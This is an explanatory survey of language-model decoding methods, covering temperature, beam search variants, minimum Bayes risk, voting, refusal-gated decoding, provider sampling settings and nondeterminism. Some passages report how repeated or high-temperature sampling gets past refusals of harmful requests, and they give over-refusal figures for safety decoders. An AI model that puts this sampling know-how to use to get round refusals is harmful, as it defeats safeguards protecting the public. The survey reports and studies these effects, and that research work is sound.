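The evidence for an effect of alignment is stronger. On the same problems, the standard deviation was about 1.6 points for the aligned 7B model and 1.2 for the aligned 70B model. Shi and colleagues attribute this mainly to the aligned models' greater confidence. On maths problems, the average entropy of the next token fell from 1.05 in the 7B base model to 0.27 in the aligned version. In natural logarithms, 1.05 is close to the entropy of an equal choice among three tokens, and 0.27 is close to that of a choice between one token at 92% and another at 8%. When one token is that likely, sampling usually picks the same token as greedy decoding.

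Shi and colleagues also measured FActScore, the share of individual facts in a text that are right, and concluded that deterministic methods invent less. Beam search scored highest, at 47.8%, but greedy decoding, which is also deterministic, scored 44.7%, below four of the six samplers, including eta at 46.8%. Scores in this test differed more between search and no search than between deterministic and random decoding.

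Two later experiments with aligned models disagree about how well alignment protects accuracy. Grover (2025), in *Reliability Under Randomness*, gave three models 240 short arithmetic problems and told them to answer with only a number. Mixtral, an aligned model, got 30.4% right with greedy decoding and 30.3% at a temperature of 1. Qwen2.5-3B, also aligned, went from 11.7% to 12.1%. A base model, OLMoE, fell from 5.8% to 3.8%. Kong and Lin found that the aligned Llama-3.1-8B lost far more on GSM8K, as these results show:

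| Llama-3.1-8B, aligned | GSM8K, correct | AlpacaEval, win rate | MT-Bench, score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 77.2% | 22.9% | 7.79 |
| Temperature 0.7 | 69.1% | 25.7% | 7.83 |
| Temperature 1 | 62.4% | 23.4% | 7.61 |
| Top-p 0.95, temperature 1 | 61.3% | 23.6% | 7.63 |

The length of the answers probably explains much of the disagreement. A model that writes out its working has many chances to sample a wrong number, as in the ten-step calculation, while Grover's models were supposed to write only the result. Their low scores also suggest that they were often confident and wrong, in which case sampling could do little further harm. Kong and Lin's model did about as well or slightly better with sampling on the open-ended requests and conversations in their other two columns. The number of acceptable answers therefore still matters after alignment training.

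These figures are all for a single answer per question. When Shi and colleagues took a majority vote over 20 sampled answers, nearly every sampler beat the best deterministic decoder on maths problems.

### Working code and secure code

Code should be secure as well as correct, and Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured both in *DEEPGUARD*. Their method, DeepGuard, trains a model on pairs of vulnerable and secure programs, then adjusts the model's token scores as it writes to favour secure code. They had Seed-Coder-8B write 100 programs for each of 18 tasks in which insecure code is a common mistake. They used unit tests to check whether each program worked and the code scanner CodeQL to look for vulnerabilities.

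| Temperature | Works | Secure, among programs that work | Works and is secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 77.7% | 88.8% | 68.9% |
| 0.4 | 82.2% | 90.8% | 74.7% |
| 0.1 | 86.6% | 93.2% | 80.7% |

Lowering the temperature from 0.8 to 0.1 raised the share of programs that were both correct and secure by nearly 12 percentage points. About two-thirds of the gain came from more programs working, and the rest from fewer vulnerabilities in those that worked. Huang and colleagues argue that a low temperature makes the model less likely to choose improbable continuations, which are often vulnerable.

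That argument assumes that the model's probable code is secure, and DeepGuard had adjusted the model to make it so. The paper reports no temperature test for the unmodified model, whose usual choice was often insecure code. In one task, a program must list the contents of a folder that the user names. The unmodified model often wrote code that pasted the user's text into a system command, so an attacker could add a command to delete files. If a model gives this version a probability of 0.6 and a secure one 0.4, lowering the temperature to 0.1 makes the program less safe by raising the insecure version's share to 98%.

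The choice of decoder can make almost no difference when tests check only whether code works. *EVALOOOP* (2025) has models write a program, summarise it in words and write it again from the summary, and counts how many rounds they complete before the code fails. Across 13 models, the average was 6.38 rounds with greedy decoding and 6.37 with temperature sampling.

### Temperature and invented facts

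Many developers set the temperature to zero to prevent hallucinations, or made-up statements. Some recent evidence supports this practice. *Can Hallucinations Help?* (2025) reports that Llama-3.1-8B's descriptions of molecules became less factually consistent as the temperature rose from 0.1 to 0.9.

Other experiments found little effect or a mixed one. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) covers 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware, with models answering questions about documents they were given. Of the four temperatures tested (0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0), 0 gave the best overall accuracy in 60% of the combinations, compared with about 25% if temperature made no difference. But accuracy typically differed by only about two points between a model's best and worst temperatures, and by more than 70 between the best and worst models. For most of the models,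 a temperature of 0 also increased the rate of hallucination, so the most accurate setting didn't always produce the fewest invented answers.

In *Grounded Optimization* (2026), GPT-4.1-nano rewrote personal documents, and a detector counted invented or misplaced details. Without safeguards, it found an average of 2.48 per document at a temperature of 0 and 1.80 at a temperature of 1. With safeguards, it found fewer at 0 (0.12) than at 1 (0.24). These averages imply only about 25 documents per setting, so the totals with safeguards were three and six, and neither trend is reliable.

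Results in clinical record-keeping are similar. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Standardizing Clinical Data*, models converted patient data into a standard format, with ten runs at each temperature. GPT-4o's accuracy was 76.5% at temperature 0, 73.2% at 0.5 and 76.8% at 1. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell from 58.3% to 56.3% to 54.3%, and its results varied most at the highest temperature. *Dictionary-Augmented Large Language Model Postprocessing for Bilingual Code-Switched Medical Speech Recognition* reports that temperature had little effect on four Claude models and GPT-4.1 when they corrected nursing notes transcribed by speech recognition. GPT-4o did best at 0.6, but the improvement over 0 was too small to matter in practice.

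The results vary because a low temperature prevents unlucky draws but can't correct what a model has learned wrongly or never learned. For this reason, *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026), on industrial uses of language models, does not treat temperature as a way to reduce hallucinations. Consistent answers can make checking harder, because an engineer who asks three times and gets the same false fault code may take the agreement as confirmation.

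In some exacting work, the user needs more than the single most probable answer. *Piloting Temperature-Driven Variability in Emergency Diagnostic Accuracy* points out that a low temperature may favour the most probable diagnoses and overlook rarer ones, while a high temperature makes implausible ones more likely. Suppose a patient's chest pain has a 0.8 probability of coming from a strained muscle and a 0.05 probability of coming from a blood clot in the lung. Naming only the strained muscle would be right more often than naming any other single cause, but the doctor also needs to know about the possible clot.

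## Can a system keep the variety and remove the unsafe output?

The doctor with the chest-pain patient wants the possible clot on the list, but not a dozen absurd diagnoses. Some developers adjust a single sampler to keep the variety and remove the bad output, as with factual-nucleus sampling, which narrows the choice of words as a sentence goes on. Others combine searching and sampling by making a search return several different texts, sampling many drafts and picking one, or switching between greedy decoding and sampling depending on the context.

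### Searching for several different texts

Beam search can return its whole beam instead of only the highest-scoring text, but the texts often differ by just a word or two, because most of them extend the same opening. *Diverse Beam Search* (Vijayakumar, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) divides the beam into groups that take turns at each step. The first group does ordinary beam search. Each later group does the same, but first subtracts a penalty from the score of any token that an earlier group chose at that position.

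Suppose two groups of one text each search the tree that begins with "The", with a penalty of 0.5. The first group picks "nice", which has a log probability of −0.69. For the second group, the penalty lowers "nice" to −1.19, below "dog" at −0.92. The second group therefore picks "dog" and goes on to "The dog has", the more probable text that greedy decoding missed. With a penalty of 0.2, "nice" would score −0.89 and the second group would pick it too.

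The groups can run almost in parallel, each one step behind the one before it, so the method takes about as much time and memory as ordinary beam search with the same total width. Vijayakumar and colleagues found that penalties between 0.2 and 0.8 worked for most tasks, while much higher ones produced ungrammatical text.

They also had people compare captions for 1,000 photographs. People preferred diverse beam search 50.5% of the time for the simplest images, which is no better than chance. They preferred it 69.9% of the time for images of average complexity and 83.6% for the most complex. A close-up of a cat allows only a few sensible captions, so searching for different ones gains little.

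Meister, Forster and Cotterell (2021), in *Determinantal Beam Search*, score the whole set of texts in the beam instead of penalising one group at a time. At each step, the search keeps the set Y of k partial texts that maximises

$$\log \det(D_Y + w K_Y)$$

Here D is a table with the texts' probabilities on its diagonal, K holds the similarity of every pair, and w sets how much similarity matters. With w = 0, this is ordinary beam search. For two texts with probabilities p₁ and p₂ and a similarity of s (where a text's similarity to itself is 1), the determinant is

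$$(p_1 + w)(p_2 + w) - (ws)^2$$

so it falls as the texts become more alike. Suppose three candidates have probabilities of 0.30, 0.28 and 0.20. The first two are near-copies, with a similarity of 0.9, and the first and third have a similarity of 0.1. With w = 0.5, the near-copies score 0.42 as a pair and the first and third score 0.56, so the search keeps the less probable but different text.

Finding the best set exactly is too slow, so Meister and colleagues use an approximation. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, their formulas imply that choosing the set takes about 1.4 times as many operations as in ordinary beam search at a width of 5, and 20 times as many at a width of 20. These counts ignore constant factors and the computation needed to run the network, which is often larger.

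In a translation test, diverse beam search returned "But telling the truth is not a crime" four times in a list of five for one German sentence, while determinantal beam search returned five different wordings. In sets of 20 translations from German to English, an average of 19% of the word sequences from determinantal beam search were distinct, against 16% for the other three methods, at a similar BLEU score. From English to French, it tied at 18% with a method that adds randomness to beam search.

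Both methods are deterministic, so they avoid unlucky draws from the tail, but they don't check whether a text is right or harmless. Five wordings of a false statement or five different insults would count as diverse, so someone still has to choose from the list.

### Sampling many drafts and choosing one

Zhu and Bhat built a system of this kind for replies to hate speech. Zhu and Bhat (2021), in *Generate, Prune, Select*, call these replies counterspeech and complain that ordinary models answer almost everything with lines such as "Please refrain from using such language." Their system has three steps:

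1. A small network, trained only on replies and not on the hateful posts, turns random noise into 30,000 to 40,000 new replies. These join the human-written replies from the training data.
2. A classifier trained on 10,657 sentences that linguists had labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical discards the ungrammatical replies. This removes 36% to 49% of the candidates.
3. A second network converts the post and every remaining reply to embeddings, and the system returns the reply closest to the post.

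Two annotators compared replies from Zhu and Bhat's system with those of three other systems on 100 posts from each of three datasets. For variety, they judged ten replies at a time and could name more than one winner. On Reddit posts, they named Zhu and Bhat's system the most varied every time and never named BART. On relevance, Zhu and Bhat's system won or tied for 58% of the posts, against 47% for BART. Language quality was about the same (48% against 51%).

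The choice of reply seems to matter more than the model that generates the candidates. When Zhu and Bhat had BART generate them instead, the results hardly changed. When they skipped the grammar check, variety rose slightly, but relevance and language quality fell sharply.

The system's varied replies may not be novel, however. Zhu and Bhat present one reply as generated, "You cannot blame all people for actions of a few", followed by a sentence about banning things. Elsewhere they give the same two sentences, with one extra "the", as an example of a good reply to a different post. The system may have retrieved a human-written reply, which is reasonable, but Zhu and Bhat did not measure how often this happened.

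The pruning step checks only grammar, so generic, false and abusive replies can all stay in the pool. In the paper's example, a stock warning to review the user policies survives, and so does the nonsensical "muslims have the good to the right to build". A filter for harmful text would help but would still miss some. If 2% of 30,000 drafts were harmful and the filter caught 95% of them, 30 would remain, or about one in a thousand of the drafts left. A system that always returns the top-scoring draft would return harmful ones more often than that if they tend to score well.

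A rule that rewards closeness to the post might select unsafe replies, because a reply that repeats the post's accusation shares many of its words. The BART reply that asked how anyone could say this about "a religion that promotes terror and war" would probably score as very relevant to a post calling Islam violent.

The same approach works with large language models. *Assessing the Human Likeness of AI-Generated Counterspeech* describes a version where a model writes several replies to each post and classifiers pick one that is diverse and relevant. This method yielded 19,436 replies, compared with 14,799 from asking for a single reply, because models sometimes declined. Asking several times probably gave the models more chances to answer. That is useful when the task is legitimate, but selecting for relevance would also get past refusals of harmful requests.

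### Choosing the most typical draft

Minimum Bayes risk decoding, which returns the draft most like the others on average, needs no separate classifier. For candidates h and samples y₁ to y_N, it chooses

$$\hat{h} = \arg\max_h \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} u(h, y_i)$$

The similarity measure u could be word overlap or a neural score of how close two texts are in meaning. Suppose a model translates a sign in three ways and u is the Jaccard similarity used earlier for novelty.

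| Candidate | Probability | Average similarity to the samples |
|---|---|---|
| The shop is closed | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| The store is shut today | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| The store is closed today | 0.25 | 0.68 |

The method picks the third candidate, although it is the least probable, because it resembles both of the others. Blank translations resemble nothing else in the sample, so the method avoids them. It requires N generations and up to N² comparisons, or up to 10,000 comparisons for 100 samples.

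When answers can be converted into a suitable mathematical form, a system can calculate the best answer instead of choosing among the samples. *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (2026) does this, and points out that a method working on raw text can do no better than the best sampled answer. But a calculated answer can be one that no sample supports. If half the samples recommend 10 mg and half 50 mg, the answer that minimizes squared error is 30 mg.

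Raw text has a similar problem. *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Eikema, Rutkiewicz and Giulianelli, 2025) gives the example of a customer whose new router keeps dropping its connection. The prompt asks the model to choose between giving repair steps and writing an email requesting a replacement. Of six candidates, two gave steps, three were emails, and one mixed both. The standard method chose the mixture, the only candidate that broke the instruction.

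To see how often this happens, they built 3,000 sets from 350,000 replies, with each set mixing replies that differed in purpose, emotion or format. They then checked whether the chosen reply was also the best within its own group, for example the best of the emails. It was in only 36% of cases with one common similarity measure and 48% with another. Because they built the sets to contain several kinds of reply, these figures don't show how often a real model's samples cause this problem. When they changed the similarity measure to give more weight to replies of the same kind, win rates against GPT-4o on conversations rose by up to 13.7 percentage points.

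The same arithmetic favours bland text. Suppose four drafts answer a hateful post. Three each make a specific argument, and one says only that hatred is wrong and everyone deserves respect. The specific drafts have a similarity of 0.1 to each other and 0.4 to the bland one, because they all contain some general phrases. If each draft's similarity to itself counts as 1, the average similarity is 0.40 for a specific draft and 0.55 for the bland one. The bland draft is chosen even though the other three are specific, much as "I don't know" was chosen over a hundred different names. A charity that sampled for variety and then chose this way could end up with the stock replies it was trying to avoid.

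### Voting on one answer

For a maths problem, u can be 1 when two final answers match and 0 otherwise. Minimum Bayes risk decoding then becomes a majority vote, which returns the most common answer.

Voting adds up the probabilities of all the solutions that reach the same answer, which greedy decoding and beam search don't do. Suppose a model's most probable solution has a probability of 0.10 and gives the answer 105, while 20 other solutions, at 0.03 each, all give 115. A search for the most probable text returns 105. In 20 sampled solutions, about 12 will give 115 and two will give 105, so the vote returns 115. This may be why voting over 20 samples beat the best deterministic decoder in Shi and colleagues' maths tests.

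Voting makes the model's most common answer more likely to be the output, whether or not it is right. If each sample is right 60% of the time and the other 40% all give the same wrong answer, a vote of 21 samples is right about 83% of the time. If each sample is right only 40% of the time, the vote is right about 17% of the time. Voting does better when the wrong answers differ from each other, because the right one can then win with well under half the votes.

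A vote requires generating every sample it counts but returns a single answer, so it uses the variety of sampling without passing any of it on to the user. It also can't compare stories or counter-narratives, since no two are identical.

### Sampling only where it is low-risk

Another approach is to sample only some tokens. The selective sampling method of Troshin and colleagues does this with the classifier mentioned earlier, which switches from min-p to greedy decoding at risky steps. To label the classifier's training examples, they took problems the model had solved correctly with greedy decoding. At each step they forced the model to write each of its most probable next tokens in turn, let it finish greedily, and checked the final answer. About 500 training problems were enough, and the classifier adds little delay.

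Selective sampling decoded greedily much more often on harder problems. At a temperature of 1, it chose 2% of tokens greedily on the GSM8K school problems and 37% on harder competition problems. At a temperature of 3, it chose 17% and 44% greedily. To compare samplers across all temperatures, Troshin and colleagues measured the area under each sampler's curve of diversity against accuracy. Selective sampling scored 0.42 on GSM8K and 0.30 on the competition problems, while min-p scored 0.38 and 0.25.

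The classifier learns only from problems that greedy decoding gets right, so it learns when leaving the greedy path is dangerous but not when it would help. If the greedy answer is wrong, the classifier may keep the model on the wrong path. Each classifier also works for only one model, and its training labels depend on answers that a program can check. No such check exists for whether a reply to a hateful post is suitable, and Troshin and colleagues did not test whether their method affects toxicity.

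### Keeping the greedy refusal

Refusals are easier to detect, because models tend to word them alike. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, found that 87 of Qwen2.5's 91 greedy refusals on one set of harmful prompts began with "I'm sorry, but I". Their method uses this to decide between greedy decoding and sampling for each prompt:

1. The model starts a reply with greedy decoding. After each token, the program checks whether the text could still be the opening of a known refusal.
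2. As soon as it couldn't, the program discards this trial reply and samples a new one from the original prompt.
3. If the reply still matches when it ends, the program returns it.

An ordinary request usually fails the check within a few tokens, so the trial adds only 2.2% to 4.3% to the typical waiting time. Writing a full greedy reply first would nearly double that time. The program discards the trial before sampling a reply to such a request, so each possible reply has exactly the same probability as in ordinary sampling.

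Howard and colleagues tested seven open models with 2,650 prompts, about half of which the models should refuse. They drew ten replies to each at temperatures of 1, 1.5 and 2, and had three classifiers vote on whether each reply was a refusal. At a temperature of 2, ordinary sampling kept an average of 91.9% of the refusals made under greedy decoding, and the gated method kept 98.3%. The table gives the share of prompts refused under greedy decoding that got at least one coherent non-refusal in ten replies.

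| Model | Sampling, temperature 1 | Sampling, temperature 2 | Gated, temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.2% | 25.1% | 11.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.9% | 20.6% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 14.2% | 28.4% | 6.3% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 10.5% | 20.3% | 4.7% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 16.9% | 38.2% | 5.9% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 6.8% | 14.5% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 15.6% | 2.0% |

If every refusal failed independently 8.1% of the time, the repeated-sampling formula would predict at least one failure in ten draws for 57% of prompts. The observed range, 14.5% to 38.2%, is much lower. Some of the failures were gibberish, which the table leaves out, and the rest were probably concentrated in prompts that the models were already close to answering.

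Most refusals that the gate misses don't use the words on its list. Of the greedy refusals it sent to sampling in at least one run, 37% changed the subject, 26% argued with the request, and 25% declined in words that weren't on the list. Only 4.3% began as if they would help and declined later.

The gate preserves the model's own decisions, including the bad ones. If the greedy reply to a dangerous request is harmful rather than a refusal, the gate lets the model sample. On the largest set of prompts, Llama-3.1-8B refused 73.7% of the harmful requests under greedy decoding and 75.7% with the gate, so it still failed to refuse about a quarter of them. The gate also keeps needless refusals. At a temperature of 2, the models answered 0.2 to 8.1 percentage points fewer of the harmless prompts with the gate than with ordinary sampling. Even when a model's greedy reply was a harmless answer, 0.7%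 to 1.4% of its sampled replies were harmful, and the gate does not prevent these.

Stronger safeguards can catch more harmful requests but also leave more harmless ones unanswered. SafeDecoding uses a second, safety-trained model to influence the first two tokens. With Llama-3.1-8B, it refused 93.4% of the harmful requests in the same set. But on a smaller benchmark it answered only 33.9% of the harmless prompts, while the gated method answered 86.4%.

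Classifiers that screen each prompt preserved about as many refusals as the gate but reduced variety more. Howard and colleagues used greedy decoding for any prompt that a classifier flagged. On the smaller benchmark, one classifier left ordinary sampling on for only 23% to 39% of the prompts that the models did not refuse, depending on the model. The gate left it on for at least 98% of them in every test.

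### Can a generator cover everything valid and nothing invalid?

Pure sampling can produce any text, valid or invalid, while greedy decoding produces only one text per prompt. Theorists have asked whether a generator with unlimited examples and computing time could produce all the valid texts and no others.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) treat this as a game in *Language Generation in the Limit*. An adversary secretly picks an infinite set of valid texts from a known list of candidate sets, which may be infinite. It then reveals the valid texts one at a time, so that each eventually appears. After each one, the generator must produce a valid text that has not yet appeared. They proved that, for any such list, some method makes only finitely many mistakes. The result is surprising because earlier theory had shown that, for most lists, no method can reliably identify the set the adversary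 picked.

Suppose numbers stand in for texts, and the valid set is either all the integers or all the integers from some starting point upwards. A generator that always adds one to the largest number it has seen is never wrong, but it never produces a number below the ones it has seen, so it may miss half of what is valid. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's general method also loses breadth, because it keeps moving to smaller sets that fit the examples. They asked whether this loss is unavoidable.

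Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, proved that for most lists of candidate languages, a large class of generators, including models that predict the next token, cannot learn from examples to cover all valid output and nothing else. Suppose the valid set is either all the integers or all the integers from some starting point upwards. An adversary shows the generator 0, 1, 2 and so on. The valid set might start at 0, so the generator must eventually settle on the numbers from 0 upwards. The adversary then shows it −1, continues until it settles on the numbers from −1 upwards, then shows it −2, and so on. If the generator settles every time, the adversary reveals every integer, and the generator has been too narrow infinitely many times. If at some stage it never settles, it fails on the set that starts at the lowest number shown so far.

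Later results are more encouraging if the generator can leave out some valid texts. In *Characterizations of Language Generation With Breadth* (2024), the same three researchers removed a technical condition from their proof, but also identified lists for which a generator can cover all but finitely many valid texts. Suppose the valid set is either all the integers or all except one. The generator can go through the integers in a fixed order and leave out the first that has not yet appeared among its examples. It eventually leaves out only the invalid integer if there is one, and otherwise misses one valid integer. Kleinberg and Wei's *Density Measures for Language Generation* (2025) showed that some method can always cover a positive fraction of the valid set, under a precise definition of "fraction".

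The proofs rely on assumptions that rule out much of what matters in practice:

- There is no deadline. The generator may make its last mistake only after more examples than anyone could collect.
- Every example is valid, whereas real training text contains errors and abuse.
- A text is either valid or not. A counter-narrative can be more or less suitable, and its suitability depends on the post it answers.
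- The valid sets are infinite. With a limit of 1,000 tokens per text there are only finitely many possible sets, and the impossibility proof no longer applies, although learning the right set could still take far too long.
- Breadth means covering every valid text, or nearly every one. A charity worker needs only a few good drafts.

The generator in the impossibility proof also receives only valid texts. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas found that if it receives both valid and invalid texts, labelled as such, it can achieve validity and breadth together for any countable list. In the integer game, it can treat every integer as valid until it receives an invalid one, then start from the smallest valid number it has received. They suggest that human feedback after pretraining gives language models this information about invalid texts. Failed unit tests and drafts that a charity worker rejects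 supply the same kind of information.

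## Can users still choose the decoder, and does a deterministic setting repeat itself?

Most ways of combining variety with safety require control over how the model picks each token. Anthropic and Google have withdrawn the temperature, top-p and top-k settings from their newest models, so the companies now decide how those models sample. Older models and open-weight models still accept these settings, but even a temperature of 0 doesn't guarantee the same reply twice.

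### What the providers allow

Developers send requests to these models through an API, an interface that lets one program use another. Under the current rule in Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, a request to Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, or to a later model fails if it sets any of the three settings to a non-default value. The API version that Anthropic released on October 21, 2026 removes the settings for every model, so a developer who wants to change the temperature on an older model, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6, must use an earlier API version. For its newest model, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave out all three settings.

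Google withdrew the settings more gradually. Its *Gemini 3 developer guide* still allowed them but strongly recommended a temperature of 1.0. From Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite onwards, Google ignores them, and it has announced that future generations will return an error. *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash* also tells developers to delete them. The rule covers all later releases, so it should also apply to Gemini 4 Argon, released on October 13, 2026.

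The clearest account of which OpenAI models accept which sampling settings comes from a table a user posted in *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. The user noted that reasoning models generally accept no sampling settings. The exception was GPT-5.2, which accepted temperature and top-p if the developer turned reasoning off. The table ends with GPT-5.2, from December 2025, so it doesn't cover later models.

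| Provider and models | Temperature, top-p and top-k |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 and later | Non-default values cause an error |
| Earlier Claude models | Usable only through older API versions |
| Gemini 3 | Accepted, but Google advises a temperature of 1.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite | Ignored |
| OpenAI reasoning models up to GPT-5.2 | Generally not accepted, according to users |
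| GPT-5.2 with reasoning off | Temperature and top-p accepted, according to users |

An ignored setting can mislead people more than an error does. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, also ignores the decoding settings for Claude Sonnet 5, according to its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. A researcher who requested a temperature of 0 through OpenRouter would get sampled replies and might blame the variation on hardware. A rough check is to request a very high temperature and see whether the text stays as fluent as before, in which case the setting probably has no effect.

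### The reasons for the change

Google says it keeps the temperature at 1.0 because Gemini 3's reasoning is optimised for that value. It warns that lower values can cause looping or worse performance, particularly on hard mathematical and reasoning tasks. This is consistent with the loops that Pipis and colleagues found in open reasoning models at low temperatures. The same reason could apply to strict top-p settings, which can also cause loops, but it doesn't explain why Google also withdrew temperatures above 1.

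Anthropic gives no specific reason. It says in its notice only that it sometimes deprecates settings that no longer apply to current models, and it recommends guiding the model with prompts.

Watermarking is another possible reason, though neither company gives it. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes a hidden pattern that lets someone with a secret key estimate whether Claude was involved in writing a text. Where several words would do equally well, an ordinary sampler picks one using a random number, while the watermark uses the key and the preceding few words. Greedy decoding uses no random numbers, so a watermark of this kind would have nothing to change, and at a low temperature it would have less to change. On some older Claude models, text may not reliably carry the watermark if the user changes temperature, top-p or top-k, according to Anthropic's *How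 Claude marks AI-generated content*.

However, Anthropic began rejecting the settings in April 2026, four months before it published its explanation of the watermark. The change could still be connected to the watermark, since European Union rules on marking AI text were already planned, but the evidence is circumstantial.

### Instructions, schemas and repeated requests

Google recommends a system instruction with explicit rules "to improve determinism". The instruction is part of the text that the model reads, so it changes the next-token distribution from which the sampler draws. A decoder setting changes only how the program picks a token from the model's distribution.

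A decoding setting has an exact effect, but the effect of an instruction depends on the model. Top-k with k = 1, for example, always removes every token except the most probable one. If an instruction to answer only "yes" or "no" raises the probability of a valid answer from 0.9 to 0.999, about 10 replies in 10,000 will still break the rule, down from about 1,000.

An instruction's effect can also change when the provider updates the model. Claude Fable 5.1 usually obeyed a line such as "answer directly without deliberating". In Anthropic's tests, the same kind of line didn't stop Claude Fable 5.2 from thinking first at medium effort or above. Anthropic tells developers to delete such lines and lower the effort setting instead.

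Instructions can do some things that temperature can't. If two customers describe the same delay to a parcel in different words, a model using greedy decoding might refund one and refuse the other, and repeat both decisions every time. A written rule that parcels more than ten days late qualify for a refund makes it more likely that both customers get one. Instructions can also add variety. In Verbalized Sampling, asking for several answers produced more varied ideas than raising the temperature did.

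A schema is stricter than an instruction because the developer specifies the format of the reply and the provider makes the model's output fit it. Google's example asks for a football result with fields for the winner, the score and the scorers. Providers usually enforce the format with a kind of cutoff that, at each step, gives a probability of zero to every token that would break it. The content can still vary within the format. If the schema allows only "refund" and "no refund", and the model gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, replies will still vary between the two.

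Anthropic lets organisations that manage their own encryption keys use schemas on Claude Opus 5.5 but not on Claude Fable 5.2.

A user can also send the same request several times and choose among the replies, or take a vote. In the refund example, two single replies agree 58% of the time. If two people each take the majority of 21 replies, their results agree about 95% of the time. Voting can therefore make a sampler's decisions nearly repeatable, but 21 replies cost 21 times as much as one. Gemini 3 and later models don't support Google's earlier setting for getting several replies to one request, so each reply needs its own request.

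A company that only needs to give the same answer to the same question can save the first reply and send it again. This is more repeatable than any decoder, but it doesn't work when users word their questions differently.

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can still use any decoder, including greedy decoding, beam search, min-p or a sampler of their own design, because their own computer calculates the probabilities. Companies that host these models usually offer fewer options. Together AI, for example, documents temperature, top-k and top-p, and suggests a temperature of 0 for factual work, 0.7 for chat and 0.9 to 1.2 for creative writing. It advises users to follow the model developer's recommended values where there are any.

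### Why a temperature of 0 can give different replies

Cohere, another provider, tells its users that a temperature of 0 "will always yield the same output". This is true in theory, because a temperature of 0 means greedy decoding, but *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes two sources of variation that remain in practice: hardware rounding and changes the provider makes to its system.

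Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, suppose a computer keeps four significant digits and adds 1000, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 1000 + 0.4, it rounds 1000.4 to 1000, and adding the second 0.4 gives 1000 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and then rounds 1000.8 to 1001. Real chips keep more digits, but a language model performs an enormous number of additions for each token.

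The order changes because providers process many users' requests together in batches to save time, and the software splits up the arithmetic differently for different batch sizes. The same batch might give the same result every time, but a user can't control who else is sending requests. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, identified this as the main reason for the variation in a September 2025 post, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Joshi and colleagues summarise.

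The rounding usually doesn't matter because the most probable token is well ahead, but it does when two tokens are almost tied. In an example from Joshi and colleagues, a recipe calls for "sugar, flour, and", and the model gives "eggs" a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499. A tiny change in the arithmetic reverses the order, so greedy decoding picks "butter", and the rest of the recipe can be quite different.

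Longer replies are more likely to diverge. If rounding changed the chosen token at one step in 5,000, two 1,000-token replies would differ about 18% of the time, and two 10,000-token replies, a plausible length for a reasoning model, would differ about 86% of the time.

The differences can affect test results as well as wording. Joshi and colleagues cite experiments by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy on the same test varied by double-digit percentages between runs at a temperature of 0. They also report that final answers, such as the letter chosen in a multiple-choice test, tend to be much more stable than the text around them. Rounding may also explain some of the cases in Larsen's tests where a prompt got both refusals and help at a temperature of 0.

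A fixed random seed has the same weakness. In the dart example, if token C's piece runs from about 0.65 to 0.80, a dart at 0.71 picks C despite small rounding differences, but rounding could put a dart at 0.6500001 on either side of the lower cut. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* describes repeating a reply with a fixed seed as a best effort and doesn't guarantee identical replies.

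Thinking Machines Lab showed that engineers can remove the effect of batching. They rewrote the small programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, so that additions happen in a fixed order whatever the batch size. Repeated runs then gave bit-for-bit identical output. The new kernels are slower because the fixed order rules out some optimisations. Later versions for vLLM and SGLang, two programs widely used to run open models, reduced the slowdown, but Joshi and colleagues say it is still noticeable.

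Fixed kernels don't help if the provider changes the model or moves it to different hardware. According to Joshi and colleagues, OpenAI promises only "mostly consistent" replies and returns a system fingerprint, a code that helps developers notice when the system has changed.

### Is a repeatable reply desirable?

Thinking Machines Lab treats the variation as a bug, and engineers have good reasons to agree. If output is repeatable, a developer who rewrites a prompt and gets a worse reply can tell that the new prompt caused the change, and a tester can confirm that a reported fault is gone. Repeatable output also helps in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own replies. If the program that generates those replies rounds numbers differently from the program that trains the model, the model in effect learns from a slightly different model.

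Consistent treatment of users is a weaker argument for deterministic decoding than it seems, because repeatable output guarantees the same treatment only for people who write exactly the same thing, and hardly any two people do. Suppose a model screens loan applications and gives "approve" a probability of 0.51 for a borderline one. Sampling would give two identical applicants different decisions about half the time, which is hard to defend. Greedy decoding would approve both, but if one applicant described the same finances in slightly different words and the probability fell to 0.49, it would reject that applicant every time.

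Joshi and colleagues take the opposite side, with the slogan "deterministic inference kills". They argue that a language model represents a distribution of possible replies, so a single fixed reply hides most of what it can do. They report four experiments in support:

- On following instructions, one deterministic reply per prompt underestimated both what models could do and how easily they failed when the researchers reworded or reordered the prompt.
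- Some abilities that appeared suddenly in larger models under repeated sampling were invisible under greedy decoding. If a model solves a problem in three samples out of ten but its most probable answer is wrong, a greedy test scores it as zero.
- Methods that compare several lines of reasoning, such as voting, got much worse without sampling. This is almost true by definition, since 20 identical solutions can't outvote anything.
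- Deterministic tests missed rare harmful replies, as Angell and colleagues also found. Joshi and colleagues add that determinism makes an attack easier to reuse, because a prompt that works once will keep working.

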